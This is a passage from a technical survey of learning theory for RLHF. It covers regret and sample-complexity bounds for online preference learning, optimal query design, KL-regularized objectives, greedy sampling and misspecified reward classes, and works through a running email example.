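The first two questions concern the same mixture of courtesy and length, while the third isolates length. If the learner had started with 100 old comparisons of A with C, the surprise for that pair would have been 0.01, and for the other two pairs it would have been close to 1. The learner would have chosen a comparison involving B immediately and learned the missing weight on courtesy.

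This calculation doesn't use people's answers, so a learner could choose all its questions in advance, and the fixed-data theorem would then apply without the extra logarithm. The questions depend on earlier answers if, for example, the learner weights pairs by the estimated slope or drops responses that already look poor.

### The elliptical potential lemma

In the table, the determinant of M rises from 1 to 11, 21 and 33. Each round multiplies it by one plus the surprise of the chosen pair: 11 = 1 × (1 + 10), and 21 = 11 × (1 + 10/11). This identity holds for any sequence of pairs. But if no feature difference is longer than 1, the determinant after T rounds can't exceed (λ + T/d)^d. Write q_t for the surprise of the pair chosen in round t. Taking logarithms gives

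Σ_t log(1 + q_t) ≤ d·log(1 + T/(λd)).

For λ of at least 1, no surprise exceeds 1, and then q_t ≤ 2·log(1 + q_t). Hence

Σ_t q_t ≤ 2d·log(1 + T/(λd)).

This is the elliptical potential lemma. In a space with few dimensions, the average surprise per round soon becomes small, even if an adversary picks the pairs. With two features, λ = 1 and 1,000 rounds, the total surprise is at most about 25, an average of 0.025 per round.

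The lemma and the query rule together give coverage. The rule chooses the pair with the largest surprise in each round, and no pair's surprise ever rises, so after T rounds every available pair's surprise is at most the average over the chosen pairs. The lemma bounds this average by (2d/T)·log(1 + T/(λd)). The error in any pair's estimated reward gap is at most f_T times the square root of this bound, which is of order d/(γ√T), up to logarithmic factors.

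A greedy policy is then safe. If it picks the wrong response, the estimate must have ranked that response above the best one, so the loss is no larger than the estimation error for that pair. With fixed data, the learner needed pessimism because it could overestimate a response whose reward was very uncertain, but the query rule leaves no such response.

The offline theorem assumed that the data covered the best policy, whereas the online theorem assumes that the learner can show people any pair that matters. This is plausible for a short list of candidate emails. With a language model, however, people can only compare responses that have been generated, so coverage is limited to that pool of candidates.

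### Low regret while learning

Comparisons that help the learner estimate the reward can give users worse responses. If real students receive the responses, the regret relative to sending A both times is on average 1.5 for showing B and C, 1 for A and C, and 0.5 for A and B. A learner that keeps comparing all three pairs equally often will learn an accurate reward, but its regret after 1,000 rounds is about 1,000.

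To keep regret low, a learner should stop showing responses that can no longer be the best. Pacchiano and colleagues apply this idea to whole trajectories. In each round, their algorithm keeps every policy that might still match or beat each of the others, given the confidence set. It then picks the two whose difference in average features is most uncertain, runs both, and asks a person which trajectory is better.

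The regret bound follows in a few lines. The best policy π⋆ stays among the contenders as long as the confidence set contains the true weights. Any other contender π can lose to it by at most twice the uncertainty about the difference between them. Since the algorithm chose the most uncertain pair of contenders, that uncertainty is at most f_t·√q_t, where q_t now refers to the difference in average features. Summing over rounds and applying the elliptical potential lemma gives

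regret ≤ 2·Σ_t f_t·√q_t, which is of order (d/γ)·√T up to logarithms.

The person compares two sampled trajectories, not two averages, so the proof also has to relate the matrix for the samples to the matrix for the averages, which adds to f_t. The dependence on d and T is close to the best possible, according to known lower bounds for related problems. A trajectory's features need not be a sum over its steps, so the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far in the trajectory.

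This bound assumes known transition probabilities, as in the theorem for fixed comparisons of trajectories. Pacchiano and colleagues also drop that assumption. They estimate the transitions from experience and add a bonus for policies that visit rarely tried states and actions. With N_s states and N_a actions, this adds terms of order

H²·√(N_s·N_a·d·T) + H^(3/2)·N_s·√(N_a·d·T).

The regret still grows as √T, but the bound is of little use when the number of states is very large, as it is for conversations.

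Keeping every policy that might still be best is a form of optimism, which means acting on the highest reward consistent with the data. Online learning corrects optimistic mistakes because the learner tries the overrated response, people reject it, and its estimated reward falls. With fixed data, nobody tries the response, so the mistake persists. Low regret also guarantees a good final policy, because a policy drawn at random from the T rounds has an average loss equal to the regret divided by T. But a good final policy does not guarantee low regret, as the learner with a regret of 1,000 illustrates.

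Nobody can list all the plausible policies of a language model. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) makes optimism practical by changing the training objective. The underlying idea is to choose a reward that fits the answers well and also promises a high value for the best policy:

maximise [log-likelihood of the answers] + α·[best achievable value under r].

Here value includes the KL penalty (1/η)·KL(π, π0) for moving away from the starting model π0, and the number α sets the strength of the optimism. DPO rests on the fact that any reward r and its best policy π satisfy

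r(s,a) = (1/η)·log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)) + a constant for each prompt.

Substituting this formula turns the bonus, measured relative to responses from π0, into −(1/η) times the average of log(π/π0) over those responses. Maximising it makes π less likely to repeat responses the starting model already produces. The method is therefore DPO with one extra term. The theorem covers general function classes, not only linear rewards, but requires deterministic transitions, which text generation has.

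### A good final policy

If only the final policy matters, a learner can show people bad responses. It must then decide how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among the available pairs, a problem statisticians call optimal design. A G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty in any pair's estimated reward difference, while a D-optimal design minimises the volume of the confidence set. In 1960, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that the same division achieves both.

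In the email example, this design gives each of the three pairs a third of the budget. If Σ is the average of x xᵀ under the design, x·Σ⁻¹x equals 2, the number of features, for every pair. In general, with d features, the smallest achievable maximum of x·Σ⁻¹x over the pairs is d. A coverage term of √d in the fixed-data bound changes the rate from √(d/n) to d/√n, the same rate as the sequential query rule.

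Das and colleagues select the prompt and both responses adaptively, using surprise weighted by the estimated slope of the sigmoid. In the email example, an answer about A and C carries about half as much weight as one about A and B, because the reward gap is larger. Their final policy acts greedily on the average of all the estimates made along the way. With high probability, its loss at every prompt is at most of order

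d·√(1/(γT)),

up to logarithms and powers of the bound on the weights. The careful weighting replaces 1/γ by its square root. Das and colleagues believe that the square root is unavoidable in this setting, though they don't prove it.

They also show how badly a learner can do if it picks prompts uniformly at random. Their example has N prompts with two responses each. The feature difference is (1, 0) for all but one of the prompts and (−1/2, √3/2) for the odd one. The true weights are α·(1/2, √3/2), with α = 2·log(N − 1), so the first response is better by α/2 on every prompt. With N = 10,000 and 100 questions, a uniform learner will probably never draw the odd prompt, and people will almost always pick the first response on the others. With probability at least 0.98, the estimate is (α, 0), which favors the worse response on the odd prompt and gives a loss of about 9.2 there.

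The query rule of Zhu and colleagues selects the odd prompt by the second question because, after one ordinary question, that prompt has a surprise of 0.875 and the others have 0.5 (with λ = 1). If people answer both questions correctly, the estimate equals the true weights because the example is symmetric.

What this result implies about uniform sampling in general depends on how loss is measured. Das and colleagues measure it on the worst prompt, but averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the uniform learner's loss is less than 0.001. The result matters most where a rare prompt is important, such as a medical emergency among everyday questions.

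Neither surprise nor the volume of the confidence set takes account of how the final policy will use the reward. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a criterion that does. They first generate many responses to each prompt, then choose which pairs to send to labellers, and finally train with DPO. Under a design D, the loss of the final policy, including the KL penalty, is at most

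(C/n)·tr(I·Σ_D⁻¹).

Here Σ_D is the covariance of the feature differences under the design, and I measures how sensitive the best policy's probabilities are to the weights. For a policy with probabilities proportional to exp(θ·φ), I is the covariance of the features of its responses. They also prove a lower bound with the same trace on every estimator's loss, averaged over a range of possible true weights. The loss falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n because the KL penalty smooths the problem.

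Suppose that η = 1 in the email example and that the starting model gives the three responses equal probability. The best policy then sends A, B and C with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The criterion assigns about 51% of the comparisons to A and B, the two responses this policy sends most often. It assigns about 29% to A and C and about 20% to B and C.

Calculating I requires knowing the true weights. Han and colleagues substitute the starting model's weights and prove that the resulting design is within a constant factor of the optimum if the two sets of weights are close. In the email example, the substitute design gives each pair a third, and its trace is only about 8% above the minimum. In simulations with 12 features, their design's loss was 4–44% smaller than that of Dope, an earlier design method, and 58–61% smaller than that of a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, another earlier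 method. Drawing pairs according to the starting model's probabilities did poorly. The analysis doesn't require martingales, because all the pairs are fixed before the first label arrives.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set a stricter goal, which is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a pool. Their method uses the position of each confidence interval as well as its width. If the interval for a pair's reward gap lies entirely above zero, the learner already knows which response is better, and asking again is a waste even if the interval is wide. A narrow interval that contains zero still needs work. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

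(width of the interval on each side) − |estimated gap|.

Suppose d pairs each depend on a separate weight, and the gap is ε for one pair and 1 for the rest. A rule that only equalises uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it measures every pair as finely as the hardest one. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the equalising rule needs about 10,000 labels and the greedy rule about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

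For a second algorithm, Zhao and Jun prove a bound that adapts to the difficulty of the problem. The number of labels is, to leading order and up to logarithms,

ρ⋆ = min over designs of max over pairs of (x·H⁻¹x)/(θ⋆·x)²,

where H is the covariance of the feature differences, weighted by the slope of the sigmoid. The ratio compares the variance of an estimated gap with the square of the gap itself. No method that is reliable on all such problems can improve on ρ⋆ by more than a constant, but the constant depends on the largest gap. It is about 1.2 for a gap of 2 and about 2,750 for a gap of 10. The upper bound also contains other terms, including one for a warm-up phase that grows as d² divided by the smallest slope.

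The algorithm's confidence intervals are valid only for pairs chosen without using the answers. So it uses one set of answers to choose the pairs, then asks people about all those pairs again and fits the final reward to the new answers. This doubles the number of labels in the main phase but avoids the need for a martingale bound.

Whether near-ties are worth so many labels depends on what the reward model is for. A policy that confuses two responses whose rewards differ by ε loses only ε in reward. Zhao and Jun argue, however, that a reward model should do more than identify the best response, since a model that always finds the best of three may still misorder the other two.

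### Why a large reward range is costly

All these bounds depend on the slope of the sigmoid, so large reward gaps weaken them in the adaptive setting too. At a gap of 10, the slope is about 1/22,000. In 22,000 comparisons, the expected number of wins for the worse response is about one at a gap of 10 and about a third at a gap of 11, so even that many comparisons hardly distinguish the two gaps.

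Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the problem to one step in the analysis of optimistic methods. The proofs control the error in predicted choice probabilities and then convert it into an error in reward:

error in reward ≈ (error in choice probability) / (slope at the gap between the two responses).

If rewards span a range R, the division can multiply the error by about e^R. Real tasks can have a large R because, when a question has a single correct answer, people prefer it to a wrong one almost every time.

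The gap in this formula is the difference in reward between the two responses being compared, and the learner chooses which responses to compare. If three responses have rewards 0, 10 and 11, comparing each of the better two with the worst produces a win nearly every time and leaves their order unknown. Comparing them with each other gives the better one 73% of the votes, so a few dozen answers are enough to rank them.

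Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that a poor choice of comparison can stall a learner for an exponentially long time. One of their examples resembles these three responses. The worst has reward 0, the best has R and the other has R − 2, and the starting model almost always gives the worst. The learner draws one response from its current policy and the other from the starting model, a scheme that Li and Yan take to represent *Exploratory Preference Optimization* and a similar method called SELM. With probability at least 1/64, every comparison for up to e^R/2 rounds (about 11,000 when R = 10) is an easy win over the worst response. In that case, the learner rates the other two equally and loses at least 0.01 per round. The example proves that the exponential dependence can occur, but it doesn't show that it is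 typical, because both the probability and the loss are small.

Drawing both responses from the current policy, as the method VPO does, can also fail. Suppose that the best of three responses has reward 1, the other two have reward 0, and the learner happens not to try the best one in the first round. VPO measures optimism relative to a fixed comparison policy, which in the simplest version always gives the best response. The gaps between the best response and the other two are still uncertain, so the optimistic estimate rates the other two as high as possible and the best one as low as possible. The new policy then gives the best response with probability at most e^(−ηR), and the learner keeps comparing the two bad ones with each other, which does not reduce the uncertainty about these gaps.

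With probability at least 0.16, this stall lasts for e^(ηR)/2 rounds, with a loss of at least 1/2 per round. Li and Yan report that OpenAI's best settings for InstructGPT correspond to η between 50 and 100. With η in that range, the stall would outlast any realistic training run even for R = 1. However, this example rules out learning about one response from others, which a real model can do because it shares features across responses.

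### Changing the comparison

Chen and colleagues remove the exponential factor by improving the comparison policy in stages. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, starts with the original model as the comparison policy. In each of a stage's T rounds, it draws one response from the policy in training and one from the comparison policy. Its optimism bonus favors a high predicted win rate against the comparison policy rather than a high predicted reward. At the end of the stage, the trained policy becomes the new comparison policy, and the process repeats about R times.

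Early on, the comparison policy may be far worse than the best one, and a win rate near 100% gives little idea of the remaining distance. But a policy that wins much more than half the time must have a reward higher by at least some constant. Each stage therefore improves the comparison policy by at least that much, and after about R stages it is close enough to the best for win rates to be informative. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response beats the comparison response by at most 1 in reward, its loss in reward is at most 20R times its loss in win rate, so the conversion factor is linear in R instead of exponential.

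The algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best with a number of comparisons of order

d·R⁷·log(|𝓡|/δ)/ε²,

up to further logarithms, where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. This answers an open question from *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. R⁷ is still a large number. At R = 10 it is ten million, while a bound that grows as 1/γ² has a factor of about 490 million and one that grows as 1/γ, like that of Das and colleagues, has only 22,000. Ignoring everything else in the bounds, R⁷ becomes smaller than e^R only when R exceeds about 21.

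In its main form, the theorem assumes that the probability that a person prefers one response to another is linear in known features of the pair, whereas the earlier theorems assume a linear reward. An extension covers more general classes. The theorem also requires that the best policy not be too far from the starting model in KL divergence.

Li and Yan update the comparison in every round. Their algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measures optimism relative to the latest policy as well. The comparisons thus address the uncertainty that drives the exploration, and the opponent improves along with the learner. Without a KL penalty, the regret for K possible responses is of order

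(K^(3/2)·R^(3/2) + K²·R)·√T,

up to logarithms. With a penalty, the regret grows as T^((η+1)/(2η+1)), multiplied by a polynomial in K and R and a factor for how far the starting model departs from human preferences. The exponent is 2/3 at η = 1 and approaches 1/2 as the penalty weakens. Li and Yan conjecture that some slowdown of this kind is the unavoidable cost of removing the exponential factor.

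Their theorem covers a setting without prompts or features, so the learner has to learn about each response separately. The factor of K², where K is the number of possible responses, is harmless when choosing among ten emails, but for a language model's vast number of possible responses it is far worse than the exponential factor it replaces. SE-POPO's bound depends on the number of features instead of K.

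## Guarantees when the policy is held close to a reference model

Most of the bounds so far measure a policy only by its reward. In practice, developers also penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model π0, where training starts. With this penalty, a small error in the estimated reward lowers the objective by only about the square of that error, and an online learner's regret can grow as a power of log T instead of √T. But the penalty also changes which policy is best, so a learner can have low regret on the penalized objective and still lose a lot of reward.

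### The best policy under the penalty

The KL divergence KL(π, π0) is the average of log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies agree and infinite if π ever gives a response that π0 never gives. For a prompt s, the penalised value of a policy is

J_η(π) = E_{a∼π}[r(s,a)] − (1/η)·KL(π, π0).

To find the policy that maximises it, define

π_r(a|s) = π0(a|s)·exp(η·r(s,a)) / Z_r(s),

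where Z_r(s) = Σ_a π0(a|s)·exp(η·r(s,a)) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this definition for r and substituting the result into J_η gives

J_η(π) = (1/η)·log Z_r(s) − (1/η)·KL(π, π_r).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π = π_r. So π_r is the best policy, and the objective is exactly (1/η)·KL(π, π_r) lower for any other policy π.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(η·r) lies between 1 and exp(η), and so does its average Z_r. Hence

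exp(−η) ≤ π_r(a|s)/π0(a|s) ≤ exp(η)

for every response and every possible reward function. Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to one response, and the ratio has no upper limit.

In the email example with η = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the best policy sends A, B and C 2.0, 0.73 and 0.27 times as often as π0 does. Rewards in this example span 2 instead of 1, so the limits on these ratios are exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 and exp(2) ≈ 7.4.

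### Why the loss depends on the squared error

Suppose the learner has an estimate r̂ and uses the policy π_r̂. Write Δ = r̂ − r for the error. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that

J_η(π_r) − J_η(π_r̂) ≤ η·E_{a∼π′}[Δ(s,a)²],

where π′ is the best policy for some reward between r and r̂. The square appears because π_r sits at the top of a smooth hill, where the slope is zero, and a small step away from the top costs an amount proportional to the square of the step. Without the penalty there is no hill. The policy jumps from one response to another as soon as their estimated order flips, and the loss can be as large as the error that caused the flip.

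If the learner overestimates the reward of A by 0.2 in the email example, it sends A 71% of the time instead of 67%, and the penalised value falls by 0.0042. An error of 0.1 reduces the value by 0.0011, about a quarter as much.

Earlier proofs missed this. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, had already formulated RLHF as a one-step problem with a KL penalty and designed algorithms for fixed, online and mixed data. Their online bound still requires on the order of d²/ε² comparisons for a loss of ε, the same dependence on ε as without a penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, locate the slack in a decomposition much like the one behind pessimism:

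- the true minus the estimated reward of π_r, which is −0.1330 in the example with an error of 0.2;
- the estimated minus the true reward of π_r̂, which is 0.1416;
- the difference between the two policies' penalised values under the estimate, which is −0.0044.

The three terms add up to 0.0042, but an optimistic proof drops the two negative ones, so its bound is about 0.14.

The squared error also makes the regret grow more slowly. Without a penalty, the regret was a sum of terms f_t·√q_t, where f_t is the radius of the confidence set and q_t is the surprise of the chosen pair, and it grew as √T. With the penalty, the terms become η·f_t²·q_t. Their sum is at most η·f_T² times the total surprise, and the total surprise is logarithmic in T by the elliptical potential lemma.

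Zhao and colleagues (2025) turn this into a theorem for an algorithm called KL-UCB. After each round, it fits the reward by least squares, adds a bonus b(s,a) that is large for unfamiliar responses, and uses the policy proportional to π0·exp(η·(r̂ + b)). With high probability, the regret is of order

η·d_R·log(N_R·T/δ),

where N_R is the number of candidate reward functions and d_R, the eluder dimension, extends the idea of total surprise to nonlinear rewards. For linear rewards d_R itself grows as d·log T, so the regret grows as log² T or so. At a million rounds, log² T is about 190 and √T is 1,000. The theorem assumes that the learner observes a noisy numerical reward after each response, though the authors expect it to carry over to comparisons.

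The gain has a limit. Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove that, on some problems, any learner needs on the order of

min(η/ε, 1/ε²)·log N_R

comparisons to bring the penalised loss down to ε. The first term is smaller only when ε is below 1/η. For the values of η between 50 and 100 that Li and Yan report for InstructGPT, the penalty therefore speeds up learning only once the loss is below 0.01 to 0.02.

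### Greedy sampling

KL-UCB needs a bonus, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Di Wu and three co-authors dropped it in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their online algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with the reference model, π̂_1 = π0.
2. In round t, draw a prompt, one response from the current policy π̂_t and another from π0.
3. Ask a person which response is better.
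4. Refit the reward r̂_t to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
5. Set π̂_{t+1} proportional to π0·exp(η·r̂_t) and return to step 2.

The theorem assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a finite class of N_R candidates contains the true reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is then of order

exp(η)·d_R·log(N_R·T/δ).

The exponential comes from one step of the proof. The loss depends on the squared error averaged over π′, but the learner has collected its data with π̂_t. Each of these policies is within a factor exp(η) of π0, so they are within exp(2η) of each other, and the average squared error under one is at most exp(2η) times the average under the other. The learner therefore keeps collecting information about every response that π0 gives. In the email example at η = 1, the current policy sends C at least 4.5%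 of the time, however bad its estimated reward.

Optimism avoids the conversion. If the bonus makes every estimate too high, the errors Δ are all positive, and a policy that shifts towards overestimated responses puts more weight on large errors. The average squared error is then greatest under the optimistic policy, which is also the policy used to collect the data. The bound of Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore grows in proportion to η.

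The greedy method also works with a fixed set of comparisons. Let C be the largest ratio between how often π0 would produce a pair of responses and how often the dataset contains its two members, counting the first and second responses separately. Then

6η·exp(2η+1)·C·log(N_R/δ)/ε

comparisons are enough for a penalised loss of ε. Pessimism protected the learner against a response that it overestimated for lack of data. Here the ratio bound limits how much probability such a response can gain, and the coverage condition requires data on every response that π0 gives. The four-action problem on which the unpenalised greedy learner failed violates this condition, because its dataset never includes a₄. If π0 could give a₄, C would be infinite.

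### Does the learner really not need to explore?

The greedy algorithm adds no bonus, but it still explores because half of the responses it shows in every round come from the reference model. The regret in the theorem counts only the other half. In the email example at η = 1, a response from π0 loses 0.31 in penalised value on average, so 1,000 rounds of reference responses lose 309. This loss matters if the people comparing responses are users, but not if they are paid labellers. The regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues would include it, because that bound counts both trajectories.

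The size of the constants also matters. The theorem's statement shows exp(η), but the constant in the proof is 4η·exp(2η+1). The table compares this constant with what the penalised optimum achieves in the simplest case, where π0 gives two responses, with rewards 1 and 0, equally often.

| η | exp(η) | 4η·exp(2η+1) | How often the penalised optimum gives the better response | Reward it loses per round |
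|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 20 | 13,000 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

A policy of this form can lose at most 2 in penalised value per round, so at η = 10 the bound is vacuous for about the first 26 billion rounds, even with d_R and the logarithm set to 1. At η = 1 the bound is informative, but a learner with no penalised regret would still earn 270 less reward over 1,000 rounds than one that always gives the better response.

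Wu and his co-authors leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A small example shows how it can arise. Suppose η = 10 and the reference model almost always writes a blunt line with reward 0, but one time in 148 writes a courteous note with reward 1. The learner has two candidate reward functions, which rate the note at 1 and at 0. The first person who compares the two responses prefers the blunt line with probability 0.27. If so, maximum likelihood selects the candidate that rates the note at 0, and the greedy policy returns to π0. A pair with one response of each kind then appears about once in 75 rounds, and the learner loses about 0.49 in each round until one does. With η = 20 and a note that appears one time in 22,000, the wait is about 11,000 rounds. An optimistic learner would keep sending the note, because one unfavourable answer would not make it rule out the candidate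 that rates the note at 1.

The experiments in *Greedy Sampling* use six fixed responses, five-dimensional features and η = 1, and compare the greedy method with optimistic ones over five repetitions. The regret curves have nearly the same shape, and the greedy method ends with slightly higher regret. Further runs at η = 2 and η = 3 also converge. These results support the theorem where its constants are moderate, but they provide little evidence about values of 50 or 100, which the experiments don't test.

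### Is the penalised optimum the right target?

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that theorems of this kind, which prove convergence to the optimum of the RLHF objective, do not justify the objective itself. If the penalty stays fixed as data accumulate, it keeps the policy from matching what the data support. If the penalty shrinks to zero, the policy ends up giving a single response to each prompt, which is undesirable in a language model.

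The paper's alternative starts from an ideal language model π⋆ and assumes that people's choices reveal its probabilities:

P(a preferred to b) = π⋆(a|s)^c / (π⋆(a|s)^c + π⋆(b|s)^c), for some c > 0.

This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward c·log π⋆(a|s). Under suitable coverage, three training objectives produce policies whose KL divergence from π⋆ falls as 1/n. One of these objectives is the usual RLHF objective with an added entropy term.

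The assumption avoids the dilemma, but it is a strong assumption about what people's disagreement means. With c = 1, if 73% of people prefer A to B, the ideal assistant writes A 2.7 times as often as B. A developer might reasonably want it to write A every time. The conventional objective at least lets the developer make that decision by setting η.

### What the reference model must supply

The penalty limits the learner to responses that π0 can produce. How much coverage π0 must provide among those responses depends on the method.

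Zhao and colleagues (2024) measure coverage with D². For numerical ratings, D² is the largest ratio between the squared disagreement of two candidate rewards on any one response and their average squared disagreement on responses from π0. For comparisons, they compute this ratio after removing a constant offset between the two rewards for each prompt. If each response has its own unrelated reward, D² is on the order of one over the probability of the rarest response under π0, which is too large to be useful for a language model. With d linear features, a well-chosen π0 can reduce D² to order d.

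The algorithm collects comparisons in two batches. The first, of order η²·D², comes from π0. The learner fits a reward to it and uses the corresponding policy to generate a second batch, of order η/ε, then refits the reward to both. After the first batch, the estimated reward is within 1/η of the true reward everywhere, so the probabilities under the corresponding policy are within a constant factor of those under the optimal policy. This replaces the factor exp(2η) in the greedy proof with a requirement on π0. With η = 10, D² = 20 and ε = 0.01, the batches contain about 2,000 and 1,000 comparisons, ignoring logarithms and constants. One of those constants is exp(B), where B is the largest reward, because the sigmoid flattens when the difference in rewards is large.

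The coverage term is added to the other terms in the bound instead of multiplying them, and the learner needs only one update between batches. Needing only one update suits developers who find it expensive to collect labels while a model is changing.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) makes a weaker assumption about the reference model π0. It assumes that no policy within a certain KL divergence of π0 gives any response more than C_loc times as often as π0 does. Zhao and colleagues (2024) calculate that the resulting rate is of order C_loc²/ε², and improve it to C_loc·η/ε under the same condition. Whether the dependence on coverage can be made additive under this weaker condition is an open question.

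Song and colleagues also explain why methods that use only fixed data, such as DPO, need broader coverage. In the email example, suppose that every comparison is between A and B. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio π(A)/π(B), so a policy that sends C 99% of the time fits the data as well as any other if it splits the remaining 1% between A and B in the right proportion. An algorithm that samples responses from its own policy and applies the KL penalty to them would detect the shift towards C. If its reward estimates are also limited to the true range of −1 to 1, it can never send C more than 67% of the time, whatever its estimate of C's reward. These online samples need no human labels, because the algorithm can compute the penalty without them.

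New labels also help. Xiong and colleagues report that practical versions of their algorithms outperformed DPO and RSO, a method based on rejection sampling, in experiments on real language models. These experiments measured the quality of the trained models and did not test the rates in the theorems.

### Preferences without a reward

Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. No reward function can produce this cycle. The general preference model allows it, because it assumes only that each pair has some probability P(a beats b) and that P(a beats b) + P(b beats a) = 1.

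Without a reward, the best policy needs a new definition. *Greedy Sampling* follows earlier work in treating the problem as a game between two policies. The first player tries to maximise, and the second to minimise,

P(π₁ beats π₂) − (1/η)·KL(π₁, π0) + (1/η)·KL(π₂, π0).

The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π_e and neither can gain by changing it. If the opponent's policy is fixed, a response's win rate against it plays the part of the reward, so the earlier formula for the best policy applies:

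π_e(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s)·exp(η·P(a beats π_e)).

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so Wu et al. solve it iteratively. They start from some policy, compute win rates against it, update the policy and repeat, which converged in their experiments. In the cyclic example with equal reference probabilities, the equilibrium policy sends each email a third of the time, and each email wins exactly half its comparisons against that policy.

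Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the ratio bound holds without an assumption about the size of rewards. The learner also does not need to convert choice probabilities into reward differences, the step that weakened the guarantees for large reward gaps under the Bradley–Terry model.

The greedy algorithm changes in two places. It fits the preference probabilities themselves in step 4, and it uses their equilibrium as the next policy in step 5. Its loss in a round is the amount by which the policy falls short of the equilibrium value when it faces its worst opponent. The theorem again gives regret of order exp(η)·log T, where earlier work implied √T. But the constant in the proof is

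4η·exp(3η)·(4η²·exp(6η) + 1),

which is already about 130,000 at η = 1. Much of the increase arises because an error in the estimated preferences also changes which opponent is worst. The theorem drops the Bradley–Terry model and the reward function, but it still assumes that the learner's class contains the true preference probabilities.

### How tight the bounds are

A multi-armed bandit, with a single prompt, K unrelated responses and numerical ratings, is simple enough that its regret is almost completely understood. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of KL-UCB in this setting. If η is at most √(T/K), the algorithm's regret is of order η·K·log² T, apart from logarithms of K and 1/δ, and no algorithm can do better than η·K·log T in the worst case. The general theorem of Zhao and colleagues (2025) gives a bound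 with K² instead of K. If η is larger than √(T/K), the regret is of order √(KT) up to logarithms, as in a bandit without a KL penalty.

The boundary is at T = K·η² rounds. With ten responses (K = 10), a learner leaves the √T regime after 1,000 rounds at η = 10 and after 25,000 at η = 50. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may not have optimal regret in the ordinary sense. KL-UCB's rate has no factor exponential in η, which suggests that the exponential factor in the greedy theorem comes from the greedy method or its proof.

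### Other penalties

Some developers replace the KL penalty because a policy can still exploit errors in a learned reward under it. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, cover a whole family of penalties of the form E_{a∼π0}[f(x)], where x = π(a|s)/π0(a|s) and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Their optimistic algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, and its regret is of order

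η·C_f·d_R·log(N_R·T/δ).

The constant C_f measures how much the policy changes when the reward changes. It is the largest value of 1/(x·f″(x)) over the policies the learner might use.

| Penalty | f(x) | 1/(x·f″(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π, π0), the usual choice | x·log x | 1 |
| KL(π0, π) | −log x | x |
| Jensen–Shannon | x·log x − (x + 1)·log((x + 1)/2) | 1 + x |
| KL plus chi-squared | x·log x + (x − 1)² | 1/(1 + 2x) |

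For the usual penalty, C_f = 1, so this theorem gives logarithmic regret from comparisons with no factor exponential in η. Adding a chi-squared term makes the constant smaller, because the policy then changes less when the reward changes. With KL(π0, π), the constant is the ratio x itself. For η above 1, x has no fixed upper bound and grows as the best response becomes rarer under π0. The theorem excludes the plain chi-squared penalty and total variation, for which the formula for the best policy does not hold.

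The bonus is still hard to compute, so Wu and colleagues propose a second algorithm. It explores where the policy is most sensitive to the reward, according to the derivative of f, and they prove that its loss falls as 1/T.

### When the reward class is wrong

All these theorems assume that some candidate reward is exactly right. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, assume instead that the best candidate is within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and response. They add ζ to the bonus of KL-UCB and prove that the regret is of order

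η·[d_R·log(N_R·T/δ) + T·ζ²].

The second term grows linearly with T, so a misspecified learner no longer has logarithmic regret. But the error is squared, for the same reason as before. With ζ = 0.1, the extra loss per round is of order 0.01 at η = 1 and 0.1 at η = 10. Squaring the error no longer helps once η exceeds 1/ζ.

For problems with H steps, Zhao and colleagues (2025) obtained logarithmic regret with an additional factor of H² by replacing the best policy with the learned one, one step at a time. Each replacement is a one-step problem in which future value serves as the reward. Hong and colleagues extend this to misspecified value functions, where the extra term becomes η·H³·T·ζ². For 10 steps, η = 1 and ζ = 0.1, this term is of order 10 per episode, as large as the maximum total reward if the reward at each step is at most 1.

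Their algorithms receive numerical rewards and require the value of ζ, though a further procedure can search over possible values. Hong and colleagues leave to future work both learning from comparisons and handling reward errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous. A uniform bound ζ provides little information about such errors, and other research suggests that a KL penalty may not protect against them.

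## Guarantees for demonstrations

The theory of comparisons extends to demonstrations if the learner knows all the alternatives the expert could have chosen. The error in the estimated reward then falls with the number of observations at the same rate as it does for comparisons. The first published bound on this error depends on the number of alternatives, which can be enormous, but a sharper analysis removes this dependence. Demonstrations still provide little information about options the expert avoids.

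### One choice among all trajectories

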